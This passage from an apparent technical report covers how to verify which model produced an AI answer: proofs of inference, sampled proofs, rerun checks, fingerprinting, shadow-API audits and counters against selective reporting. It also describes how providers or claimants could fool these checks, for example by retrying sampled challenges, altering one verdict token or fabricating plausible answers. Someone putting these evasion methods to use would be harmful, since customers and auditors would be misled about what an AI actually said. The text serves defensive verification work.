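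The team also tested proofs that check every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in speed. A customer should insist on such a proof, but it can fail on replies from an ordinary model because it checks them against a whole-number version. The team scored 192 replies that the model had generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, using the whole-number version. Every reply contained at least one token that was not the whole-number version's top choice. The team computed only the scores and did not run the full cryptographic check, but an exact proof would have failed on all 192.

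According to Solberg, FlashProve's whole-number model and a 16-bit version had different top tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token had a 6.8% chance of differing, independently of the others, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in a thousand times. The mismatches are therefore not evidence that anyone swapped the model. They do mean that a provider can't attach exact proofs to the answers it already serves, and would have to serve the whole-number model instead.

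FlashProve's second policy, for stored replies, accepts a token that is not the model's top choice if the token stays within set limits. Ticong warns that passing this test does not establish how the text was produced. For example, if the model's top choice for the first word of its verdict is "One" and "No" is a close second, a version that starts with "No" could also pass under loose enough limits, even if a person typed it.

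Neither policy checks the random sampling of tokens, so the exact policy suits only replies in which the model always picks its top choice. A truncated reply also passes. If the full text was "No critical flaw found in the motor module. The safety cut-off can fail.", the firm could present only the first sentence with a valid proof. Sable prevents this because its proofs also cover the rule that decides when the model stops.

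The limit of 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words of English including the request, is a more basic obstacle. The firm could submit only a short piece of code at a time, and it would learn little from separate reviews about how the pieces work together.

Customers also need the exact request to check a proof. FlashProve hides the weights but not the text, so the firm would have to give its code to the customers or to an auditor. Checking against the visible request makes the proof stronger evidence than a signed transcript in one respect. A provider's signature is valid even if the provider secretly added instructions to the request, but an exact proof would fail if those instructions changed the answer, because the visible request would no longer produce it.

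### The proved protocol and the running program

Anthropic's team used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. These proofs cover a mathematical description of the protocol. The programs that people run are written separately, and a mistake in implementing the protocol could make them accept a false proof.

The team narrowed this gap by releasing two checking programs. One is slow and written in Lean, and the team proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The other is written in C++ for everyday use and has no such guarantee. The two programs agreed on every proof the team tried. A customer could run the slow one as well when a large contract depends on the verdict.

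Even so, the team does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code describe exactly the same system. Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but a person still has to read the definitions and decide whether they mean what the paper claims. The team includes an interactive tool for this, and took particular care to make the statements readable because Claude had helped to optimise the system.

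Nobody has formally verified the prover, the program that makes the proofs. This is mainly a problem for the provider, because a faulty prover can't get a false statement past a sound checker but might leak information about the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that the time needed to produce a proof may depend on the weights, which could also leak information about them, and the release does not address this. FlashProve also reveals the model's architecture, which companies often keep secret.

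### Who might use it

Anthropic suggests that a developer could use FlashProve to prove that a particular model had reviewed a software library for vulnerabilities, which is almost exactly the case of the firm with the control software. It also suggests that independent evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one on sale, and that companies could detect a compromised server. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that such proofs could also help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", rules that would slow the development of AI.

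Anthropic has built a prototype of FlashProve, but Claude customers can't yet get a proof of anything Claude writes. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use the system. Ticong found that the code repository describes it as an unmaintained research artefact.

Maverick is an open model, so anyone with suitable hardware can already download its weights and the FlashProve code and prove an answer without help from Meta or Anthropic. If the firm did so, its customers would need to trust only the checking program and the commitment, not the firm's computers.

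### Checking random samples

A prover can save most of the work by proving only part of the computation. It commits to all the intermediate values, and a random challenge then decides which steps it must justify. If a share *f* of the steps is wrong and the challenge picks *m* steps independently, the chance of catching at least one wrong step is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*

With 300 samples, the result depends heavily on how much of the computation is wrong:

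| Share of wrong steps | Chance of detection with 300 samples |
|---|---|
| half | practically certain |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 in a million | 0.03% |

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) developed a method of this kind in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The prover stores the record of the computation in a hash tree and opens entries along randomly chosen paths through it. They tested the method on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. Proving took milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. The paper appeared at a peer-reviewed IEEE conference on trustworthy machine learning.

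Sampling works well against a provider that wants to save money. Running a cheaper model than the promised one makes nearly every step wrong, so even a few samples will find an error. Sampling is much weaker against someone who wants to change a verdict. A claimant who runs an open model honestly for 400 tokens and alters only the step that chose "One" has changed a tiny share of the computation, and 300 samples will almost certainly miss it. Customers who suspect a claimant should ask for a full proof if the claimant is the one making it.

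### FlashProve-Next

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to sample the computation of closed models as providers run them today, with floating-point arithmetic and random choice of tokens. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher.

The provider's software records intermediate values while the model answers. Afterwards, a separate program commits to them and proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation are correct to within a set rounding error. Without this tolerance, honest providers' replies would fail because of ordinary rounding differences, as all 192 replies did in Anthropic's test. Each block starts from the recorded values, so small errors don't build up across blocks. Song reports no false alarms in 1.85 million blocks of matrix computation from five models.

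By default, however, FlashProve-Next tolerates a bad share of just under half. A provider could skip almost half of the computation in one category, or replace almost half of the tokens in every answer, and still pass. Song defends this default by listing the ways providers might realistically cheat. Swapping the model makes practically every block bad, and storing the weights with fewer digits made 68% of the blocks bad in one of Song's measurements. The guarantee explicitly excludes changes to a few tokens after an honest run, so the system offers little protection against a doctored verdict.

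A provider could do better by designing its cheating around the test. Song describes a trick that erases most of the work on the earlier part of a text in a way that looks consistent from block to block. This could save about 70% of the work of processing the text, while only about 4% of the blocks would count as bad. Song considers the trick too exotic to be worth preventing, and has not measured how much it would harm the answers.

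The savings are also still theoretical. On a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, one proof took 450 seconds of GPU time, though checking it took about ten milliseconds. Song's argument that this version hides the weights is incomplete.

### Retrying until the sample suits

In a proof that works without a live checker, a hash of the prover's commitment determines the random sample of steps to check. A prover can try to get a different sample by changing a meaningless random value in the commitment, which changes the hash. The prover can inspect each sample in private and publish the proof only if the sample misses the incorrect steps.

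At *f* = 1% and *m* = 300, a dishonest prover passes about 5% of the time, so it needs about 20 attempts on average to pass. Each attempt may require only some new hashing, because the prover can see which steps the challenge picked before it starts the compute-intensive proof. The advertised 95% chance of detection then gives very little protection against a prover that can keep retrying.

Repeated attempts are much less of a threat to a full proof. The chance that a false one passes Solberg's checks is about one in 2^103, too low for any realistic number of attempts to overcome. A sampled proof can reach similar odds with enough samples. Song assumes that a cheat might make up to 2^64 attempts, about 18 billion billion. If half of the steps are wrong, 105 samples miss all the wrong ones with probability 2^−105. Over 2^64 attempts, the chance that any succeeds is about 2^−41, less than one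 in a trillion.

Song takes this many samples from each of three parts of the computation, for a total of 315. Customers who want to tolerate less need more samples, with 615 for a limit of 30%, 981 for 20%, and 2,073 for 10%. The computation needed for proving grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples.

Another remedy is to let someone else choose the challenge. An auditor could pick random numbers after the prover has committed, but other customers would have to trust that the auditor picked them honestly and at the right time. A public source of randomness, such as a lottery draw held after the prover publishes its commitment, would convince more people. Song has a version that uses an outside seed and takes only 153 samples, but its guarantee is weaker. The prover could still abandon a proof after an unlucky draw and start again with a new commitment, so customers would need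 to see the abandoned attempts too.

### Whose weights they are

A valid full proof shows that an answer is consistent with the committed model. Like an enclave's measurement, the commitment is useful only to customers who know what value to expect. If they don't, the firm could train a small model to give every program a clean verdict and label its commitment "Llama 4 Maverick". Ticong advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity, not just from the service they are checking.

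With an open model, customers can sometimes compute the expected commitment themselves from the weights alone. This works for Solberg's commitment, which is a plain hash-tree root, but not for commitments that use secret random values, such as FlashProve's.

For Claude or GPT, only the provider can say which commitment belongs to which model. Its claim is more credible if it publishes the commitment before anyone knows which answers will matter, in a place where it can't replace the commitment unnoticed. An evaluator could then test the model on software with known flaws and demand a proof for each answer. The measured error rates would be tied to that commitment, whatever the provider calls the model, and a customer could apply them to a later review whose proof contains the same commitment.

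FlashProve complicates this arrangement because the provider must make a new commitment after about 16 million requests. With fresh random values, the new commitment would look unrelated to the old one, even if the weights were the same. Customers would need a further proof that both commitments are to the same weights, or the evaluator would have to test the model again.

A proof also doesn't show that the answer was the only one. FlashProve's exact policy doesn't allow tokens to be chosen at random, so repeating an identical request won't produce a different verdict. But the firm could reword the request or add a harmless comment to the code, and each version would get a new answer with its own valid proof. Sable allows random choice and fixes it with a number from the user, so the provider can't steer the result. But when the firm is the user, it can try one number after another until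 the model returns a clean verdict.

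## Checking the model by re-running it or testing the service

Customers can't get a proof of inference for an answer from Claude or ChatGPT. If someone doubts the firm's clean verdict, a simpler check is for an auditor with access to the code to send the same request to the same model and see whether the same answer comes back. But the answers often differ even when both the original run and the rerun are honest.

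### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Most of the variation between runs comes from random token sampling. The model clears sound software in 90% of runs, so a rerun on sound software would agree with the firm's clean verdict about nine times in ten, whether the firm ran the model or invented the verdict. One rerun therefore gives the auditor some evidence about the software, but hardly any about whether the firm ran the model.

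The sampling software computes its random numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always yields the same numbers. If the firm's transcript includes the seed, the auditor can reproduce those numbers exactly.

The remaining variation comes from rounding, which can depend on how busy the GPU is. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, doesn't prevent this. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers. In a mixture-of-experts model, other users' requests can also influence which parts of the model process a given token.

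Special software can remove this variation if the hardware stays the same, and a checker could then require an exact match. But providers often use several types of GPU and their own software, so a practical check has to allow for rounding differences and still detect a different model.

### Token-DiFR, one token at a time

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, checks the existing answer instead of generating a second one. At each position, the checker works out which token its own copy of the model would have picked given the same preceding text and seed. A mismatch at one position therefore doesn't invalidate the comparison at later ones. The checker can also process all positions together, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the answer.

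Suppose the model is about to write the first word of its review. It gives each candidate a score, and the software adds a random number computed from the seed, multiplied by the temperature. The candidate with the highest total wins. In substance this is the rule in Aaronson's watermark, with a seed in place of the secret key. With invented numbers and a temperature of 1:

| Candidate | Random number | Provider's score | Provider's total | Checker's score | Checker's total |
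|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.01 | 2.31 |
| One | 1.10 | 1.60 | 2.70 | 1.59 | 2.69 |

The two sets of scores differ slightly because of rounding, but both sides pick "One". The checker then computes

mismatch = highest total − total of the token in the answer

If the answer begins with "One", the mismatch is zero. If someone changed it to "No", the mismatch is 2.69 − 2.31 = 0.38, far more than rounding could explain here. Mismatches in honest runs occur when two totals are almost tied, so they tend to be small. The checker caps extreme values, averages the mismatches over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs on trusted hardware.

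Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three open models, with about a million tokens for each configuration. Over 98% of an honest provider's tokens exactly matched the checker's. Token-DiFR could distinguish a model with its weights compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting compression of the model's record of the preceding text typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. On the largest model, when honest providers could use different GPUs, the standard average could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0.

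The method needs this much text because a slightly altered model usually picks the same token as the original, often more than 95% of the time. The full model and a compressed one could both write "No critical flaw found" from the same seed, and comparing the words would not tell them apart. Token-DiFR is therefore better at checking a large batch of answers than a single answer.

Averaging also hides a single altered word. A mismatch of 0.38 on one token raises the average over 400 tokens by only about 0.001. An auditor who suspects that someone changed "One" to "No" should look at the mismatch for that word.

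### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to its next token. Rounding mostly disturbs small activations and leaves large ones nearly unchanged, so the provider's software records the positions and sizes of only the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens.

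Ong and colleagues compute a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value, and store its 128 coefficients at two bytes each. With two more bytes for a number needed to decode them, the fingerprint comes to 258 bytes. Listing the pairs directly would take six bytes each, and storing all the last-layer activations for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes, even for a small model.

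The checker runs the model over the same request and answer, finds the 128 largest values, and compares them with the stored ones. In the tests, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in rough size when both sides used the right model, even on different GPUs. A secret addition to the prompt, such as an instruction to praise tacos, changed at least 67, and a different model changed at least 125. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38, and the check made no errors in these tests. They expect small changes to the prompt or weights to be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues report that a single limit for all models misses minor changes such as compressed weights, and propose another activation fingerprint that detects four-bit compression from two tokens.

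Activation fingerprints can't show that the model wrote the text. The firm could type "No critical flaw found", run the genuine model over the typed words as if it had written them, and save the activations. The fingerprint would match, because the model did process those words after that request. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a commercial version of this trick, in which a cheap model writes the answer and the expensive one only reads it. Token-DiFR is harder to fool this way because it checks whether the model would have chosen each word.

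### Who can repeat the computation

Token-DiFR and TOPLOC both require the model's weights and the full context, including any hidden system prompt. Token-DiFR also requires the seed and the exact sampling procedure. TOPLOC doesn't need the seed, but it works only if the provider saved a fingerprint when the model answered, so it can't check a transcript that has no fingerprint.

An outsider can therefore use these methods on open models but not on Claude or GPT. Companies with closed models can still use the methods to check their own servers. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts.

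At temperature zero the seed doesn't matter, so anyone with the weights can spot-check a service that offers an open model. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. The check can catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could run the proper model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else.

### Comparing two sets of answers

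For closed models, customers have to judge the service by its answers. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, evaluated 50 defences for AI services and found that customers could not, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. Customers can run statistical tests without the provider's cooperation. The tester sends ordinary requests and compares the replies with those from a trusted source, such as the developer's own service.

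Suppose the tester asks the trusted source and the service under test the same yes-or-no question ten times each. The trusted source answers "Yes" six times and the service answers "Yes" twice. Two of the trusted source's answers, picked at random, differ in 53% of cases, and two of the service's answers differ in 36%, which gives an average of 44%. If the tester instead picks one answer from each, they differ in 56% of cases, 12 percentage points higher than that average. If both ran the same model, this gap would be around zero on average. With only ten answers from each, a gap of this size could still be chance, so the tester repeats the comparison over many questions.

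*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, applies this idea to complete answers by counting the positions at which two texts have different characters. The measure is crude, but it needs only the text. With about ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% across the changes they tried. Of the 31 commercial Llama services they tested, 11 gave answers that didn't fit the weights Meta had released. That doesn't establish fraud, because a provider may have compressed the model openly or made a mistake.

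For a closed model, comparing a reseller's service with the developer's can reveal that the reseller is serving something different. It can't show that the developer's service runs the model it advertises, because that service is the reference.

### Fingerprints made of single words

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses this to identify them. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 most often answered 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. The test asks for random choices, such as a number, a colour, an animal or a coin flip, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, giving 40 combinations of question and language. The distribution of one-word answers across all 40 is the model's fingerprint.

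Bruckner collected fingerprints from 165 models for about $34. The distance between two fingerprints runs from 0, when the answers have identical distributions, to 1, when they have none in common. Two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, and answers from different models 0.46. With the cut-off set to make both kinds of error equally common, the full test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of false ones. A smaller test with eight of the combinations, around 120 questions, had an error rate of 10.6%.

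One endpoint (a web address that offers a particular model) advertised Palmyra X5, the company Writer's own model. Its fingerprint was only 0.141 from that of an open Qwen model, about as close as two samples of one model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. The test also has trouble recognising a genuine model when different companies serve it. Of 34 pairs of services that claimed to run the same model, ten were as far apart as different models normally are.

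A dishonest provider could look for the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. To prevent this, Bruckner proposes rewording the questions for every test and mixing them with ordinary traffic. The provider would then have to imitate the genuine model's habits on any simple question, which would be nearly as expensive as running it. The argument is plausible, but Bruckner has not tested whether fingerprints stay the same when the questions are reworded. Dozens of requests for one-word answers from the same account might also stand out, even when reworded.

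The method doesn't work on models that always reason before answering, because the fingerprint depends on the model's immediate choice. These include some of the models people would most want to cite.

### The audit of shadow APIs

Some companies and individuals resell access to well-known models to people who can't afford the official service or live in a country where it isn't available. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs when they don't disclose how they get access. The team, which is not the one behind DECO, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of them published at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals. Individuals who disclosed little about their identity ran 15 of the 17.

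The team tested three of the services in depth, with eight advertised models on each. They used LLMmap, a tool that asks specially designed questions and compares the replies with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised:

| Advertised model | Model the fingerprint matched |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, on two services |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B on one service, GPT-4o on another |
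| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, on one service |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, on two services |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 on one service, Gemma-2-9B on another |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, on two services |

The 45.83% figure is better read as the share of endpoints that failed an identity check than as a rate of fraud, and it covers only three services. A nine-billion-parameter model sold as GPT-5 would be a serious deception, but four of the eleven mismatches point to a larger or newer model from the same company, which a reseller is unlikely to substitute to save money. In those cases, the reseller may have redirected an old name to a newer model, or the tool may have confused closely related models.

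Zhang and colleagues also measured the tools' error rates on endpoints they had set up themselves. LLMmap flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing flagged about 5% and missed 19%. Eleven false alarms in 24 tests would be unlikely at these rates, though the trial covered only three advertised models.

Passing the identity check didn't guarantee good answers either. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, yet they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The audit could not establish why.

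A comparison of test scores can also miss a substitution. Qwen2.5-7B, which one service apparently used in place of GPT-4o-mini, scores almost as well on difficult science questions, 43% against 45%. The gap is much larger on competition mathematics, 3% against 14%.

Many of the researchers who used these services probably did not know which model had answered. The firm with the control software could be in the same position. If it bought its review from a reseller and reported the advertised model name in good faith, it could be giving its customers the wrong name.

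### A tested service and one past answer

Suppose the firm's customers test the reseller in November and it passes every check. The firm's review dates from September, and the reseller may have changed models since then. Zhang and colleagues warn that a pass covers only the period of the test. The reseller might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it sent one in twenty, a test with 240 questions would get about 12 answers from the cheaper model, probably too few to stand out, and the firm's review could still have been one of the requests sent to that model.

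A failed test is more informative about the past, because it gives customers reason to doubt every answer from that service until someone explains the result, but it doesn't identify which answers were affected. Guan points out that fingerprints and equality tests establish something different from a signature on one particular response.

A checker can look for a model's habits in the review itself. *READER* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) has a second language model process a response, then uses that model's internal values to guess which of 100 known models wrote it. The method works on ordinary conversations, so a dishonest provider has no test questions to recognise. It named the right model for 50.4% of single responses, compared with 1% for blind guessing. With 100 responses from the same source, it was right 96.2% of the time, and its remaining errors were between models of the same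 family.

An accuracy of 50% is remarkable for a single response, but it is too low to establish who wrote the firm's review. Liu and colleagues' method also always picks from a fixed list of models, so it would attribute the review to a model even if an employee had written it by hand.

### Consistent with a rerun is not the same as run

AI systems increasingly chain several model calls, searches and other tools, which makes exact repetition even less likely. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) describes a check for such chains that accepts differences in wording. Whoever runs the chain publishes hashes of each step's input, output and context, along with a rule that limits how far apart in meaning two outputs may be. A challenger later repeats a step several times and measures how far each new output is from the recorded one. The record passes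 if the median distance is within the limit. If a step used live data, such as a web search, the challenger reuses the saved result, so the check can't show that the search returned it.

With a fixed limit on the distance in meaning between answers, the check accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But when Alimoğlu tried fabricated answers to the right question, 27 of 29 passed. A fabricated answer can easily be closer in meaning to the honest answer than an answer to a different question would be. More reruns didn't help, because they only make the estimate of the median distance more precise, and that distance was already within the limit.

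Setting a separate limit for each case, based on how much its reruns differed, caught 19 of the 29 fabrications without rejecting any honest answers. The best fixed limit that also accepted every honest answer caught nine. These numbers are small and come from an artificial test on 50 questions, and a determined forger can tailor an output to pass the check. Alimoğlu concludes that the method can show that a recorded output is consistent with reruns, but that proof that the recorded run produced it "does not hold at all".

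The firm could skip the model's review of the control software, guess that the model would probably approve it, and write a typical approval itself. If the guess was good, every rerun would be consistent with the fake approval.

However, an auditor who can repeat the review may not need the old one. A clean verdict is 4.5 times as likely for sound software as for software with a critical flaw (90% against 20%). If the auditor makes five new runs and all come back clean, that result is about 1,845 times as likely for sound software (4.5⁵), assuming the runs are independent. This is much stronger evidence than the firm's single verdict, even if the firm's record is genuine. The auditor has to make the runs, because if the firm presents five clean verdicts, nobody else knows how many runs it made to get them.

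## Run counters: showing how many times the model was asked

Software with a critical flaw gets a clean verdict in 20% of runs, so the firm with the control software would need about five runs on average to get one. It could publish that verdict and withhold the others, and no signature, attestation or proof of inference would reveal the omission.

Selective reporting means making many runs and showing only those that suit the claimant. To rule it out, customers need completeness, meaning that the record leaves nothing out. This is separate from whether the record contains anything false, which signatures and proofs help to check. A run counter addresses completeness, but only within a stated scope, such as one account during one month.

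### What hidden runs do to the evidence

Suppose customers start out thinking the software is as likely to be sound as flawed. If the firm committed to a single run and the verdict was clean, their belief that the software is sound should rise from 50% to 82%, because a single run is 4.5 times as likely to give a clean verdict for sound software as for flawed software (90% against 20%).

Now suppose the firm secretly made ten runs and showed one clean verdict. Sound software would almost certainly produce at least one. Flawed software would fail to do so only if all ten runs found the flaw, which has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. In the other 89% of cases, the firm would have a clean verdict to show. The verdict is then only about 1.12 times as likely for sound software, and belief should rise to just 53%. For *N* runs, the ratio is

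(1 − 0.1^*N*) / (1 − 0.8^*N*)

| Runs made | Chance that flawed software gets at least one clean verdict | How many times as likely for sound software | Belief in soundness, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 2.75 | 73% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.05 | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.49 | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.12 | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 1.01 | 50% |

The customers see the same verdict in every row. If they can't tell which row applies, they have to allow for the worst ones, so a firm that ran the model only once gets little credit for it and has the most to gain from a counter.

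Customers need to know the results of the runs as well as their number. Suppose a counter shows two runs, the firm presents one clean verdict, and customers know the firm stopped at its first clean verdict. The first run must then have found a flaw. This sequence has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% for sound software and 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% for flawed software, so belief in soundness should fall to 36%.

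If the firm discloses all ten runs and eight were clean, the eight clean verdicts each multiply the odds by 4.5 and the two reported flaws each divide them by 8. Together they multiply the odds by 4.5^8 / 8^2, or about 2,627, which raises belief to 99.96%.

That figure is too high if the runs share the same errors. The model clears flawed software 20% of the time on average, but perhaps one flawed program in eight has a kind of flaw that the model can't recognise, and the model clears those programs 90% of the time, as it does sound ones. If it clears the other flawed programs 10% of the time, the average is still 20%. Eight clean verdicts out of ten would then almost certainly mean that the software is either sound or has the unrecognisable kind of flaw. That result is only about eight times as likely for sound software as for flawed software, so belief that the software is sound rises to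 89%.

More runs wouldn't help, because the model treats the unrecognisable flaws exactly as it treats sound code. The same assumption would cut the ratio for an auditor's five clean reruns from 1,845 to about eight.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few providers test unreleased variants in private and publish only the score of the variant they preferred. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, ten from Google in the first three months of 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

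The more variants a provider tests, the more luck contributes to the best score. If the models are equally good and their scores vary by chance along a bell curve, the best score exceeds the true value on average by about 0.6 standard deviations for two models, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, tested this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was ordinary noise, but a provider could have gained four places by keeping the higher score. If those were 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine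 models between them.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their paper gives two different sizes for it, about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for ten in another. They could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so they show what the policy allowed but not how much Meta gained. Choosing among variants that really differ can be legitimate, since the provider may release the better model. Cohere competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

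They recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. Chatbot Arena could do this easily because every vote passes through its own system. The firm's customers have no central system that would let them count its runs.

### Changing the model or the prompt

A claimant can also get a different answer by changing the model or the prompt. Social scientists increasingly use models to label texts before they test a hypothesis. A typical hypothesis is that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how much freedom the choice of model and prompt gives these researchers.

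Researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the original human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. In 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed no significant difference between two groups, the labels from at least one combination did. In 98.1% of the cases where the human labels showed a significant difference, the labels from at least one combination did not, and in 68.3% at least one combination showed a difference in the opposite direction.

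With only the seven best models, at least one combination still produced a false finding for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Each of these models produced a false finding in 26% to 30% of such tests on average. If the errors had been independent, 35 or more combinations would have produced at least one false finding for practically every hypothesis, but for about 30% of them, none did. The errors therefore cluster on particular hypotheses, much as a model might repeatedly miss the same flaw in the control software.

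Baumann and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the differences came from the choice of model and prompt, not from repeated requests. A counter that recorded only exact repeats would have shown one run per combination. The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-4o and Qwen3, and later ones may make fewer errors. The team advises researchers to report every combination they tried and to register their choices in advance.

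### Sequence numbers signed by the provider

The provider is well placed to count runs because it handles every request. It could add a sequence number and the hash of the previous record to each signed record. If the firm then gave its customers records 1 to 6 and 8 to 10, they would know that record 7 was missing.

They would not know whether records were missing from the end. If the firm hands over only record 1, nothing in it shows whether records 2 to 10 exist. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026) discusses this weakness for logs of database access. A shortened set of records still passes its internal checks, so detecting the cut requires a number from outside the set. For the control software, the provider could sign a closing statement that the series began on 1 September, ended on 14 September and contains ten runs.

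A series that covers the firm's entire account would expose unrelated work. The firm could open a separate project for the review and have the provider number only the runs in that project, but it could then make uncounted runs outside it. The provider could instead use a request's hash to count how often the account has sent it. This reveals almost nothing about other work, but adding a harmless comment to the code changes the hash and restarts the count.

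The provider also has to decide when to number a run. If the answer is streamed, the firm could read "One critical flaw", close the connection, and try again. If the provider numbers only finished answers, the count omits the aborted run. The provider should assign the number before the model starts, so that an aborted run leaves a number without a complete answer. Customers can't tell whether the connection failed or the firm disliked the result, so the cautious rule is to treat such a run as if it had found a flaw, unless the provider can supply the rest of the answer.

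Leaving out failed runs can distort a result even when nobody intends it. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), researchers gave models business pitches with different founder profiles and asked for a decision and an amount in euros. Only 251 of 248,400 responses had the wrong format. But one model's failures clustered by founder profile and by hour, so excluding them would have biased its estimate.

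No provider is known to offer outsiders a signed count of runs. The signature Flores proposes has no sequence number, so it doesn't show whether an answer was the first or the fiftieth. Even if a provider declared that it signs everything, outsiders still couldn't see the signed answers that a firm keeps to itself. EigenAI signs its answers but includes no count in the signed message.

Providers already measure usage to bill for it, so a run counter could build on those records. A firm could show its customers an invoice, but the total would usually include all of the account's usage.

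A provider's run count is much weaker evidence when the provider also makes the claim, as when Anthropic or OpenAI presents a proof by its own model and says how many attempts it took.

### Logs that the claimant keeps

The firm could count its own runs without waiting for the provider. If it chains the entries of its log by hash, like the signed records of a conversation, deleting entry 7 breaks the link to entry 8. But the firm can repair the break by recomputing every later entry, which takes almost no time. If it gives the latest hash to an outsider every evening, it can't rewrite the earlier entries without the outsider noticing.

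A run can still be made without being logged. Doğru points out that hash chains detect the removal or reordering of existing records, but not the absence of records that were never created.

Researchers use logs like this to guard against their own mistakes. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), the software wrote an entry before and after every attempt to contact a model, including the number of retries. After an interruption, it could continue only if the log matched the beginning of a plan the researchers had fixed earlier. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) describes software that records each request before sending it. If an interruption leaves it unclear whether the request went out, the software stops instead of sending it again. These rules keep a team from losing or repeating runs by accident, but a dishonest team could contact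 the model through another program.

Doğru's remedy is to compare records kept by two different parties. In the database example, a gateway logs each access it handles, and the database keeps its own activity counters. An auditor compares the log with the change in the counters over the same period. For the control software, the auditor would compare the firm's log with the provider's usage figures. If the log lists ten runs and the provider counted fourteen, the firm has to explain the four unlisted runs.

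The comparison is harder in practice. One request can cause several database operations, so Doğru forbids matching the totals one to one and requires the operator to declare how many operations to expect. Similarly, an AI agent may call the model dozens of times for a single review. The clocks may also disagree. In one measured case they differed by three seconds, and an offset of that size can make a properly logged access look unlogged.

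Doğru's procedure rejects the whole period if any counter is lower at the end than at the start, because this means someone has reset or altered it. The procedure offers much less protection if one company controls both records, because that company can leave the same run out of both.

### Public append-only logs

People can add entries to a public append-only log, but nobody can remove them unnoticed. The operator arranges the entries in a hash tree, like the one that commits a provider to its model's weights, and signs the root. The operator can then use a few hashes to prove that a particular entry is in the log, and that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

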